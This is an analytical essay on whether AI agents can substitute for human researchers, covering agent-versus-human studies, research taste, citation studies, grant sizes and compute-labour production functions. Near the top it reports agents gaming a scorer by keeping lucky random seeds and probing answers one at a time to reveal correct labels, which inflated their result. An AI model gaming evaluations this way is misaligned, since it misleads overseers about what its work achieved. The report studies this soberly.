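Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000 for chips and model use. At $150 an hour, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, so the budgets were similar. But the tasks differed, because the agents were free to invent new methods. The result shows that the agents made a lot of progress on an open problem, but it is only weak evidence of what the same two researchers would have found if they had spent the week looking for a new method.

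The agents could also have their answers scored as often as they liked, and they exploited this. They trained many models that differed only in their random starting values and kept the one that scored highest by chance. They also changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the tricks probably made the 0.97 figure too high.

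In later tests, the best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers then took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect their way of drawing out the model's own judgements was too simple, so the method may still work at that scale.

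Wen and colleagues also compared a team of nine agents that each received a different, loosely described research direction with a team that received none. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches. The team with directions improved faster and finished higher, though the comparison included only one team of each kind. Giving agents detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse in early trials. Assigning nine broad directions takes a person far less time than choosing every experiment, so this kind of guidance would require little human attention.

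### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared agents with many more people. It covered ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each behavior in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method the agents tried had about 30 minutes of training on one H200. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

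For seven of the ten failures, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities too much.

The agents were also much cheaper. An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, so five agents working for 6.4 hours each cost about $130, and GPU time would add roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

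Chen and colleagues nevertheless say that this isn't a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers couldn't test an idea and improve it. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and because the scores are noisy, picking the highest one overstates how good the method is. The strongest alignment researchers at leading companies might have done better, given more time and more reason to try hard. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

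The lack of feedback probably mattered a great deal. A researcher whose idea improved all but one of the benchmarks scored zero and never learned which one had failed. An agent in the same position could fix the problem and try again. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method relied on the same principle of training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. The agents' advantage there may have come from refining the idea rather than from having a better one.

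These results don't contradict METR's. A human idea cost at most $1,200, well below the $3,300 at which people overtook the same model, Opus 4.8, on the speedrun. The horizon will differ between problems, but agents are likely to win when each person gets a single day. The speedrun had also been through 78 records before METR's agents started, while the small models in Anthropic's study still had obvious room for improvement. To find out whether people would overtake the agents in Anthropic's study, someone would have to give the researchers several weeks and the same scores the agents saw.

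Human ideas didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. On one failure, they also gave each of the five agents a different human idea. The team began with a wider range of methods, but the extra variety was gone after about 20 attempts. This seems to conflict with the benefit of assigned directions in the earlier study. The 30 runs of each kind are stronger evidence than one team of each kind, but they test something different, because a team whose members all start from the same good idea gains no variety.

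More searching kept raising the agents' scores, but it may not have kept making the models safer. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues tested methods from different places in the ranking in conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behavior. In these tests, a lower score means safer behavior.

| Place in the ranking of methods | Deception | Following instructions hidden in data |
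|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Better than about 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Going from the bottom to the middle brought almost all of the gain. Four methods for each failure are too few to tell whether progress then stopped or only became too slow to see. If it stopped, a company that judged its agents by their benchmark scores would keep paying for improvements that no longer made the model safer. The choice of benchmarks also matters. When a team of agents worked on one benchmark alone, its method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score there but only 2% on a related benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third.

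Agents did better at production scale when they worked directly on the large model than when they carried over a method from a small one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the agent had been working to raise that score, which covers only the ten failures in the study, while Anthropic's training has to prevent many others.

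## How much better the best researchers are

METR and Anthropic compared agents with capable researchers, but most of those researchers were probably not among the few to whom a company would give ten thousand chips. If the best researchers are far better at choosing experiments than people like these, a company that gives its chips to agents loses more than those studies suggest.

### Estimates from AI companies

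The available estimates of this gap come from asking people. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary companies, one where everyone is as good as the company's best people and one where everyone is as good as its median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster in the first company. Choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for everything else, such as better coding.

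Eight friends are a tiny sample, and they may have credited the best people with results that came partly from having more compute. If a company gives its best researchers the most compute, they will produce more than their colleagues even if their ideas are only slightly better.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, published a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Model*, in December 2025. It measures research taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment they select. A median researcher scores 1, and someone better than 99.9% of researchers scores 3.7. Scores follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so each standard deviation multiplies the score by about 1.5. One of the developers defended this shape with 12 survey responses but warned against relying on them much.

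The model then multiplies taste by the amount of experimental work:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

Better taste therefore has the same effect as extra compute. When coding labour is plentiful, throughput in the model grows as compute to the power of 0.65, so ten times the compute gives about 4.5 times the throughput. To match the top researcher, a median researcher would need 3.7^(1/0.65), or about 7.5, times as much compute. The table repeats the calculation for other researchers.

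| Researcher's rank | Value per experiment | Compute needed to match the top researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.75 | 12× |
| Median | 1.0 | 7.5× |
| 84th percentile | 1.5 | 3.9× |
| 98th percentile | 2.3 | 2.0× |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.7 | 1× |

The first row matters for agents because Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the first AI systems that code as well as the best engineers to have about 25th-percentile taste. A company could make up for that if it had spare chips, but not if its supply was fixed. Still, a 3.7-fold gap is smaller than the tenfold difference in hit rates in the earlier cost illustration. Using 3.7 there would make agents cheaper for tests costing up to about $3,600, instead of $1,000.

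Having many AI researchers might also improve their research taste, since they could debate each experiment before running it. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a very large group of AI researchers, each as good as the best human, would choose experiments two to eight times better because of its size alone. But they thought the calculation that included this guess gave too high a total, and weak researchers would presumably gain less from debating one another.

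The 2025 model uses the average taste of all researchers, weighting everyone equally, so it can't directly show how much a company gains by giving more chips to its best people. A commenter objected that top researchers contribute more than this average implies because they can set directions for others. The developer agreed that accounting for this would be more realistic, but said the model would then need to track each person's compute budget.

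On the model's curve, the average score is about 1.1 for all researchers and about 2.1 for the top tenth. As a rough estimate, the company would therefore get almost twice as much from the same chips if it moved all its experiment compute to the top tenth and they still chose every experiment as carefully. That gain is large, but much smaller than the difference between the best researcher and the median.

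### How sensitive the forecast is

The AI Futures Project also uses this gap to forecast what happens after AI systems take over AI research. It asks whether better taste alone could make progress keep accelerating, without more chips or better coding. In the model, better software produces AI systems with better taste, but each further improvement in software is harder to find. If *S* is the efficiency of the software, taste grows as *S*^*m*, while the difficulty of finding improvements grows as *S*^*β*. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(*m* − *β*), and each doubling of taste takes

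*b* = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *b* is less than 1. With the project's median values, *β* = 0.315 and *m* = 0.248, *b* is about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

The value of *m* is proportional to the logarithm of the gap between human researchers, because the model estimates how quickly AI systems move up through the human range, then uses the gap to convert each step up into value per experiment. The table varies the gap and keeps everything else at the median values.

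| Top researcher's value compared with the median's | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 2× | 2.6× |
| 3.25× | 1.3× |
| 3.7× | 1.2× |
| 5.3× | 1.0× |
| 10× | 0.8× |

The forecast changes from slowing to accelerating at a gap of about 5.3. A survey of 8 or 12 people can't reliably distinguish 5.3 from 3.7. When the project varied all the inputs together, doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations. How quickly AI systems acquire taste is also very uncertain, and no survey of human researchers can measure it.

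### Whether experts recognise good ideas

A company can give its chips to the people with the best taste only if it can identify them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their scores in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held judgements.

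The final test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were far apart. Researchers agreed with the preferred choice 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60%, give or take about ten points. The models were probably worse than the researchers at this task, but the task measures agreement, not whether the preferred project would have worked. A researcher with exceptional taste might disagree with colleagues and be right. A single model wrote all the proposals, so they may also have differed less in quality than proposals from different people.

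These findings are a problem for a company that chooses its top researchers by asking their colleagues. The company can look at researchers' past results instead, but those depend partly on how much compute each researcher had.

### The Ortega hypothesis

People have argued about the same question in human science for much longer. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset suggested in *The Revolt of the Masses* that average researchers help advance science. The Ortega hypothesis, named after him, is that breakthroughs rest on a large amount of modest work by ordinary scientists. The opposing Newton hypothesis is that a small number of great scientists produce most of the progress.

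In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested whether ordinary papers are an important foundation for later research by examining which earlier work physicists cited. They found that relatively few physicists produced the work on which later discoveries were based. Even minor papers relied disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists.

The Spectator (1972) reported that 80% of the papers *Physical Review* published in 1962 had four citations or fewer in the 1966 citation index, and 47% had one or none. But the index covered only that year, so a paper's lifetime total could be much higher.

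EASE's *A bibliometric investigation of the Ortega hypothesis* (2010) describes a later, more precise test by Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff. They reasoned that if Ortega was right, highly cited and moderately cited papers should refer equally often to work of moderate impact. The Newton hypothesis predicts that highly cited papers refer more often to other highly cited work. Several citation studies, in fields including sociology and criminology, have favoured the Newton hypothesis.

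All these studies assume that scientists cite the work they used. As The Spectator pointed out, people also cite to flatter a colleague or to show that they know the literature. *Secondary and Tertiary Citing* (Hoerman and Nowicke, 1995) traced citation errors through the literature on the Ortega hypothesis. The same errors kept reappearing, which suggests that some researchers had copied references to papers they hadn't examined. Such copying makes famous papers look more influential and leaves obscure ones with less credit.

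AI research sometimes allows a better test, because a program can measure how much each contribution helped. In the nanoGPT speedrun, shallow and moderate changes account for almost nine tenths of the total speed-up on a logarithmic scale, which looks much more like Ortega's view than the Coles' results do. But everyone in the contest started with a Transformer, which a small team had invented years earlier. The seemingly minor contributions may have been possible only because of that major one, which the contest doesn't count.

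### Large grants and small grants

Even if a few scientists contribute most, giving them more money may not produce much more. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university researchers in three disciplines who received grants from the same national agency. They compared each person's funding with the number of papers they published over four years and the citations to those papers. They assumed that impact *I* depends on funding *F* as

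*I* = *aF*^*b*.

If *b* is less than 1, doubling a grant less than doubles its impact. Two half-size grants then have 2^(1 − *b*) times the total impact of one full-size grant. The table applies this formula to Fortin and Currie's estimates.

| Discipline | *b* for papers | Papers from two half-size grants | *b* for citations | Citations from two half-size grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal biology | 0.40 | 52% more | 0.76 | 18% more |
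| Chemistry | 0.84 | 12% more | 1.14 | 9% fewer |
| Ecology and evolution | 0.39 | 53% more | 0.73 | 21% more |

Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers. Fortin and Currie also estimated that two small grants yielded 20% more highly cited papers than one large grant, so they recommended spreading money widely.

The evidence for diminishing returns is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In all three disciplines, the estimate for citations was statistically compatible with *b* = 1, at which citations per dollar don't depend on the size of the grant. In animal biology, leaving out the smallest grants raised *b* for papers from 0.40 to 0.98. The grants were also all fairly small ones for university research, so the study can't show what happens when an experiment needs more money than a small grant could provide. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*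 gives such experiments as a reason to concentrate funding, with telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples.

The agency also didn't award grants at random. If it gave more to researchers who were already successful, some of the link between money and impact is due to the researchers themselves, and extra money raises impact even less than *b* implies. Researchers whose funding increased didn't show higher impact on average. Researchers' past impact best predicted their future impact, regardless of changes in their funding.

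This persistence supports part of the case for top researchers, because it suggests that some people really are better year after year. But Fortin and Currie couldn't tell how much of it came from talent and how much from career stage, training or lighter teaching duties. And even if the best researchers are much better, they might not be able to make good use of five times the chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar guess about AI companies. If a company's best team normally has 20% of the compute, giving it all of the compute might speed up its project only about 1.5 times, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. In Fortin and Currie's formula, that corresponds to *b* ≈ 0.25. With AI systems doing the coding, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the same increase in compute to make the team about five times as fast, so *b* would be close to 1. If so, the diminishing returns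 seen in university research might not apply to a laboratory with fast coding agents.

Studies of research groups don't settle the question either. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reviews earlier work and finds some evidence that groups need about five to eight members to work well, but no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more productive per person. Analyses of Norwegian microbiologists and British research units found no relation between group size and performance.

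### Small teams and large teams

A well-known analysis of citations to 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) seemed to show that small teams have an advantage in finding new directions. According to the summary in *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), teams of three or fewer more often introduced ideas that disrupted a field, while large teams more often developed recent, popular ideas.

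Their measure compares three groups of later papers. *A* is the number that cite a paper but none of the work in its reference list, *B* is the number that cite both, and *C* is the number that cite only the earlier work. The disruption score is

(*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*).

A high disruption score means that later researchers use the new paper and ignore what came before it. Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026) that most of small teams' advantage on this score came from the length of reference lists.

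Suppose, for example, that ten later papers cite a discovery that has only one reference. Two of them also cite the reference, and ten other papers cite the reference but not the discovery. The score is (8 − 2) / 20 = 0.3. Now suppose the paper reporting the discovery had a second reference, which three more of the ten papers cite, along with 20 additional papers that don't cite the discovery. The score becomes (5 − 5) / 40 = 0, although the discovery is the same. Larger teams list more references on average, so the formula lowers their scores.

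Huang and Xie randomly removed references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors. The relationship then reversed, and larger teams scored higher. Huang and Xie also calculated the score for each reference separately and averaged the results, which would give about 0.22 in the example with two references. This version was better at distinguishing prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones, and it also rose with team size. Papers that won Nobel Prizes had an average of 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for similar papers.

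The result is new, and removing references changes more than the length of the reference list. Committees that choose celebrated papers may also favour the kinds of projects that large teams do. Even a perfect measure of disruption would be little help in deciding whether to divide chips among many agents, because a small team may consist of average researchers and a large one may be a single outstanding scientist directing many others.

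### From people to copies

Spreading grants among many scientists helps partly because their results vary so much. Fortin and Currie calculated that the best paper by a researcher with twice the average grant would get 58% more citations than the best paper by a researcher with average funding, but 14% fewer than the best paper from a pair of researchers with average funding. The pair does better because one of them is often well above average.

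Two copies of a model have much more in common than two scientists do. By Fortin and Currie's figures, the best paper from two researchers has about 84% more citations than one researcher's best paper (1.58 / 0.86 ≈ 1.84). If citations followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and half the variation came from causes the two researchers share, that advantage would fall to about 54%. Doubling one researcher's grant gives 58%, so in this example the added similarity is enough to remove the case for splitting the money.

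There is some evidence that AI systems produce less varied research than people. The research institute Ai2 simulated a year of AI research and found the simulated papers less diverse and less novel than those by human researchers. The shortfall came mainly from generating the papers, rather than from choosing teams or earlier work to build on.

Copying an excellent researcher is less valuable if the copies have similar ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that making everyone at an AI company as good as its best people would speed up research by a factor of about 2.5. They then made what they called a wild guess that using copies instead of different people would multiply the speed by between 0.28 and 0.95. Combining these figures gives 0.7 to 2.4 times the present speed, if the number of workers and their pace of work stay the same. At the low end, copies of the best researcher would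 make slower progress than the present staff. Using several different models may not help much, because almost every model in Prime Intellect's comparison found similar ideas.

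## Whether more labour helps when compute is fixed

Copies of a good researcher have to share the company's chips, even if their ideas differ. If a company goes from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 without buying more chips, each researcher has a hundredth as much compute. Economists study such problems with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. For AI research, the inputs are labour and compute, and the output is the speed of algorithmic progress.

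### How chips can set a ceiling

Most of this debate uses a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the speed of progress, *K* is compute and *L* is labour. Each equals 1 today, so *L* = 10 means ten times as much labour as now. The weight *α* is the importance of compute relative to labour today, and *ρ* sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). If chips become 1% more expensive relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs cuts its compute per worker by about *σ*%.

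When *ρ* is negative, *σ* is below 1 and economists call the two inputs complements. As labour grows, *L*^*ρ* shrinks toward zero, so *Y* can't rise above *α*^(1/*ρ*) while compute stays at 1. With equal weights and *ρ* = −0.2, ten times the labour gives

(0.5 + 0.5 × 10^(−0.2))^(−5) ≈ 2.8

times the progress, and unlimited labour gives 0.5^(−5) = 32 times. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *ρ*.

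| *ρ* | *σ* | 2× labour | 10× labour | 100× labour | 100,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.4× | 2.4× | 3.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.4× | 2.8× | 6.0× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.4× | 3.0× | 7.7× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.4× | 3.2× | 10× | 316× | No ceiling |

Doubling the labour has almost the same effect in every row, but the rows differ enormously once labour grows a hundredfold or more. A company therefore couldn't tell which row describes it by doubling its staff.

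The table's results also depend on weighting labour and compute equally. If a company divides its research budget to get the most progress for its money, each input's weight equals its share of the spending. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes compute 59% of the total. The share rises to about 75% if we count only research staff but include their equity and a broader range of research spending. With a compute weight of two thirds, about the middle of this range, and *ρ* = −0.2, ten times the labour gives only 1.9 times the progress, a hundred times gives 3.1, and the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6. The ceiling would be 14 with a compute share of 59% and 4 with a share of 75%.

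However, spending may understate the value of labour. A company can't pay more to get researchers who think ten times as fast, so its salary bill doesn't measure what they would be worth.

### Davidson's case for a higher ceiling

Tom Davidson of Forethought examined the formula because critics had used it to argue that AI systems couldn't keep speeding up AI research without more chips. Epoch AI had taken an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. That corresponds to *ρ* = −0.4 and, with the equal weights Davidson assumes, a ceiling of about 6. He says economic estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. For *ρ* = −0.2, he puts it at about 30.

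Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. The table shows that over a twofold range, a ceiling of 6 looks almost the same as no ceiling.

Davidson also points out that businesses adapt. Estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. He thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. They could probably rewrite software and plans that quickly, but they might also need large training runs to test whether a new way of working gives reliable results, and thinking faster doesn't shorten those runs.

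He also argues that the number of experiments can grow even when the number of chips is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many agents and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The formula has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever *ρ* is. The efficiency gain helps less if useful experiments have to grow along with the company's largest models.

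Davidson adds that economic estimates measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He expects limited chips to hold back gains in intelligence and speed less than gains in numbers. This is a reason to expect a lot from excellent AI researchers, but not from a larger number of poor ones. He also thinks a company would choose whichever route to better AI makes the most of abundant labour, such as improving the software around existing models, since it needs only one good route.

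He thinks *ρ* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, largely because of which ceilings he finds believable. After talking to AI researchers about what unlimited labour could do, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. His range for *ρ* therefore expresses an informed judgement about the ceiling and can't serve as separate evidence for that ceiling.

Within that range, the exact value of *ρ* matters little for the numbers of agents in the LessWrong thread. If the weights are equal and the extra workers are as good as the existing ones, fifty times the labour gives 4.9 times the progress at *ρ* = −0.2 and 7.1 times at *ρ* = 0. The difference becomes large only when labour grows by several more factors of ten. Davidson puts the chance of a rapid explosion despite limited compute at 10–40%, meaning that in less than a year, better software alone has the same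 effect as at least 100,000 times more training compute.

### When workers get in each other's way

The calculation so far assumes that a hundred workers do a hundred times as much as one. Economists often allow for a parallelisation penalty by raising the number of workers to a power below 1. A hundred workers then do as much as 25 would without the penalty if the exponent is 0.7, and as much as about six if it is 0.4.

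Greenblatt, a researcher, used a penalty of 0.4, which was about the harshest he had heard of and which he believed came from studies of software engineering. A commenter suggested that duplicated work might cause such a penalty in research, since 1,000 groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times.

Because of the penalty, faster agents are more valuable than more copies. At *ρ* = −0.2 and equal weights, making the present workforce a hundred times faster gives six times the progress. Hiring a hundred times as many workers, with an exponent of 0.4, gives 2.3 times. Fixed compute causes most of the shortfall from a hundredfold gain in the first case, and the larger number of workers adds to it in the second.

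### Four companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies instead of factories. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They then compared each company's research compute per employee, *K*/*H*, with the wage *w* and the price of compute *r*:

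ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + constant.

If companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to labour, *σ* is large. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily and *ρ* is about 0.61. Adding labour while compute is fixed can then increase progress without a ceiling. If labour and compute have equal weights, ten times the labour gives 4.6 times the progress.

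Another version of the model assumes that researchers need near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The number of these experiments depends on a company's research compute divided by its training compute. This version gave *σ* = −0.10 (standard error 0.18). *σ* cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra labour brings no extra progress unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

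The same facts can suggest either a high elasticity of substitution between compute and labour or an elasticity of zero. Suppose, as an invented example, that the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using five times as much research compute per employee. Compute use has risen much more than its price has fallen, which suggests a high elasticity (ln 5 / ln 2 ≈ 2.3). But suppose the company's largest training run has also grown fivefold. An experiment at 1% of that size now needs five times the compute at half the price, so it costs 2.5 times as much. The company still runs as many of these experiments per employee as before, so it seems unable to replace them with labour, which suggests an elasticity of zero.

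Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant. The second estimate therefore depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with wages, chip prices and the size of training runs, and they warn that it could be badly wrong.

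The ratio itself is doubtful. According to an Epoch AI estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%. The two sources may count different things as training, but the gap is very large. The estimate also suggests that the LessWrong participant's guess that companies used 4% of their compute for experiments was far too low. An error in the ratio wouldn't bias the elasticity if the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, but it would if companies had changed how they divided their chips over those ten years, which seems likely.

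Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in all their checks, but their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. Because 0.89 is just below 1, it again implies a ceiling on speed, although with equal weights that ceiling would be more than 300 times the present speed.

Neither version is clearly better. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

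Their model also shows what depends on the answer. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *F* is the combined research effort of labour and compute, the rate of improvement is

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^*φ* *F*^*λ*.

The constant *θ* sets the overall speed, *φ* reflects how much harder or easier ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and *λ* is the parallelisation exponent, applied here to labour and compute together. If labour easily replaces compute (*σ* > 1), progress accelerates without new chips when *φ* + *λ* > 1. At *σ* = 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, 1 − *α*, so the condition becomes *φ* + (1 − *α*)*λ* > 1. If *φ* is 0.5, *λ* is 0.7 and compute has a weight of two thirds, the first sum is 1.2 and the second is about 0.73, so progress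 accelerates only in the first case. If *σ* is below 1, progress accelerates only when *φ* alone is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers would already be enough to start an explosion.

### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote with Eli Lifland's help, uses a thought experiment rather than an estimated elasticity. It involves three companies that use the same total compute.

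| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
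| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one ordinary year in which its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. The comparison leaves out practical differences between running many chips briefly and running a few for decades.

Greenblatt expects NormalCorp to need at most about a tenth of its year to match the achievements of SlowCorp, which has less time, fewer people and nobody above the median. AutomatedCorp improves on NormalCorp in the same ways, so he argues that it should be at least about ten times as fast, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that slower, weaker staff would greatly hold a company back, but that faster, better staff would barely help it, has to explain why the gains would shrink so sharply at the level of today's staff.

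He tried to make the two steps comparable by assuming a much harsher parallelisation penalty for the larger company. NormalCorp has five times as many workers as SlowCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. With exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, the gains are nearly equal:

5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2.

The production function gives one possible explanation for a turning point. At *ρ* = 0, if cutting labour by some factor makes research ten times slower, increasing it by the same factor makes research ten times faster. But at *ρ* = −0.2 with equal weights, cutting labour 48-fold makes research ten times slower, while increasing it 48-fold makes research only 4.8 times faster. The argument from symmetry therefore works only if labour can replace compute fairly easily, and whether it can is disputed.

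Greenblatt illustrates this objection with wheat farming. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water barely helps. He doubts that AI research is like this, again citing the ten-million-fold growth in its compute.

A commenter replied that researchers had years to adapt to that growth. SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and with current training methods it couldn't finish a normal large run in a week. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have automated far more of its experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less. Part of SlowCorp's imagined failure therefore comes from the sudden change, and that part is weak evidence of how much extra labour would help AutomatedCorp. The commenter expected AutomatedCorp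 to have enough labour to solve its own adaptation problems.

Greenblatt also asks readers to imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people but have the same chips. Like people now, the aliens could wonder whether faster researchers would help, and they would be wrong to assume that they were already near the point where extra speed stops helping. This is a good reason not to treat human speed as special. But people do have some evidence about how close they are to that point, because researchers at AI companies compete for chips, while SlowCorp would have more chips than its staff could use.

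Greenblatt notes that the two steps also differ in the quality of the researchers, since SlowCorp loses its best people while AutomatedCorp brings everyone up to their level. If a few excellent researchers set the direction for everyone else, losing them slows progress more than adding thousands like them speeds it up. Another commenter, who worried about duplicated insights and the difficulty of managing so many groups, thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt replied that even with an exponent of 0.4, fifty times as many workers would do about as much as workers five times as fast, on top of the agents' fiftyfold advantage in speed.

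AutomatedCorp resembles the swarm in the LessWrong thread in that each of its researchers has only one H100, or about 0.8 after subtracting the fifth of the compute that Greenblatt assumes they need for their own thinking. But the thread's agents were unreliable, while AutomatedCorp's are as good as the best people in the world. Greenblatt also assumes that their ideas are varied enough to avoid most duplication. If his argument is right, excellent researchers could make rapid progress with one chip each, but it gives no reason to expect the same from poor ones. In the AI Futures model, a top researcher gets about five times as much from an experiment as someone at the 25th percentile. Dividing Greenblatt's speed-up by five gives a very rough estimate of about a fourfold speed-up for weaker agents.

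### Poor data and better experiments

Researchers have also tried to measure the returns to AI research directly. The returns are *r* if doubling research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^*r*. Progress can accelerate when *r* is above 1. The central estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are above 1, but the uncertainty ranges are wide and include values below 1.

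These estimates treat research as if automation would increase all of its inputs, but more AI labour doesn't bring more chips for experiments. If *σ* = 1 and compute's share is two thirds, only a third of the measured returns remain, so all three central estimates fall below 1.

The data behind them are also poor. Counting published papers to measure research effort misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of the network, and their use in the Transformer owed much to work on computer vision. Counting the staff and chips of AI companies misses academic research that the companies use for free. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so leaving it out overstates the growth in total effort and understates the returns. Researchers also usually have only an average rate of algorithmic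 progress over several years, so they can't tell whether progress sped up when companies hired more people or bought more chips.

Even perfect historical data would come from a period when labour grew far more slowly than it would with automated researchers. The formula for *r* also puts no limit on how much work can be done in parallel, so with enough researchers it would predict any amount of progress in five minutes, before a single large experiment could finish.

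A company could learn more by randomly assigning its researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much they achieve. Random assignment matters because companies, like grant agencies, may give the most to people who are already successful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes randomly varying labour too, but notes that this would be expensive with human teams. AI labour would cost less. It would be even cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

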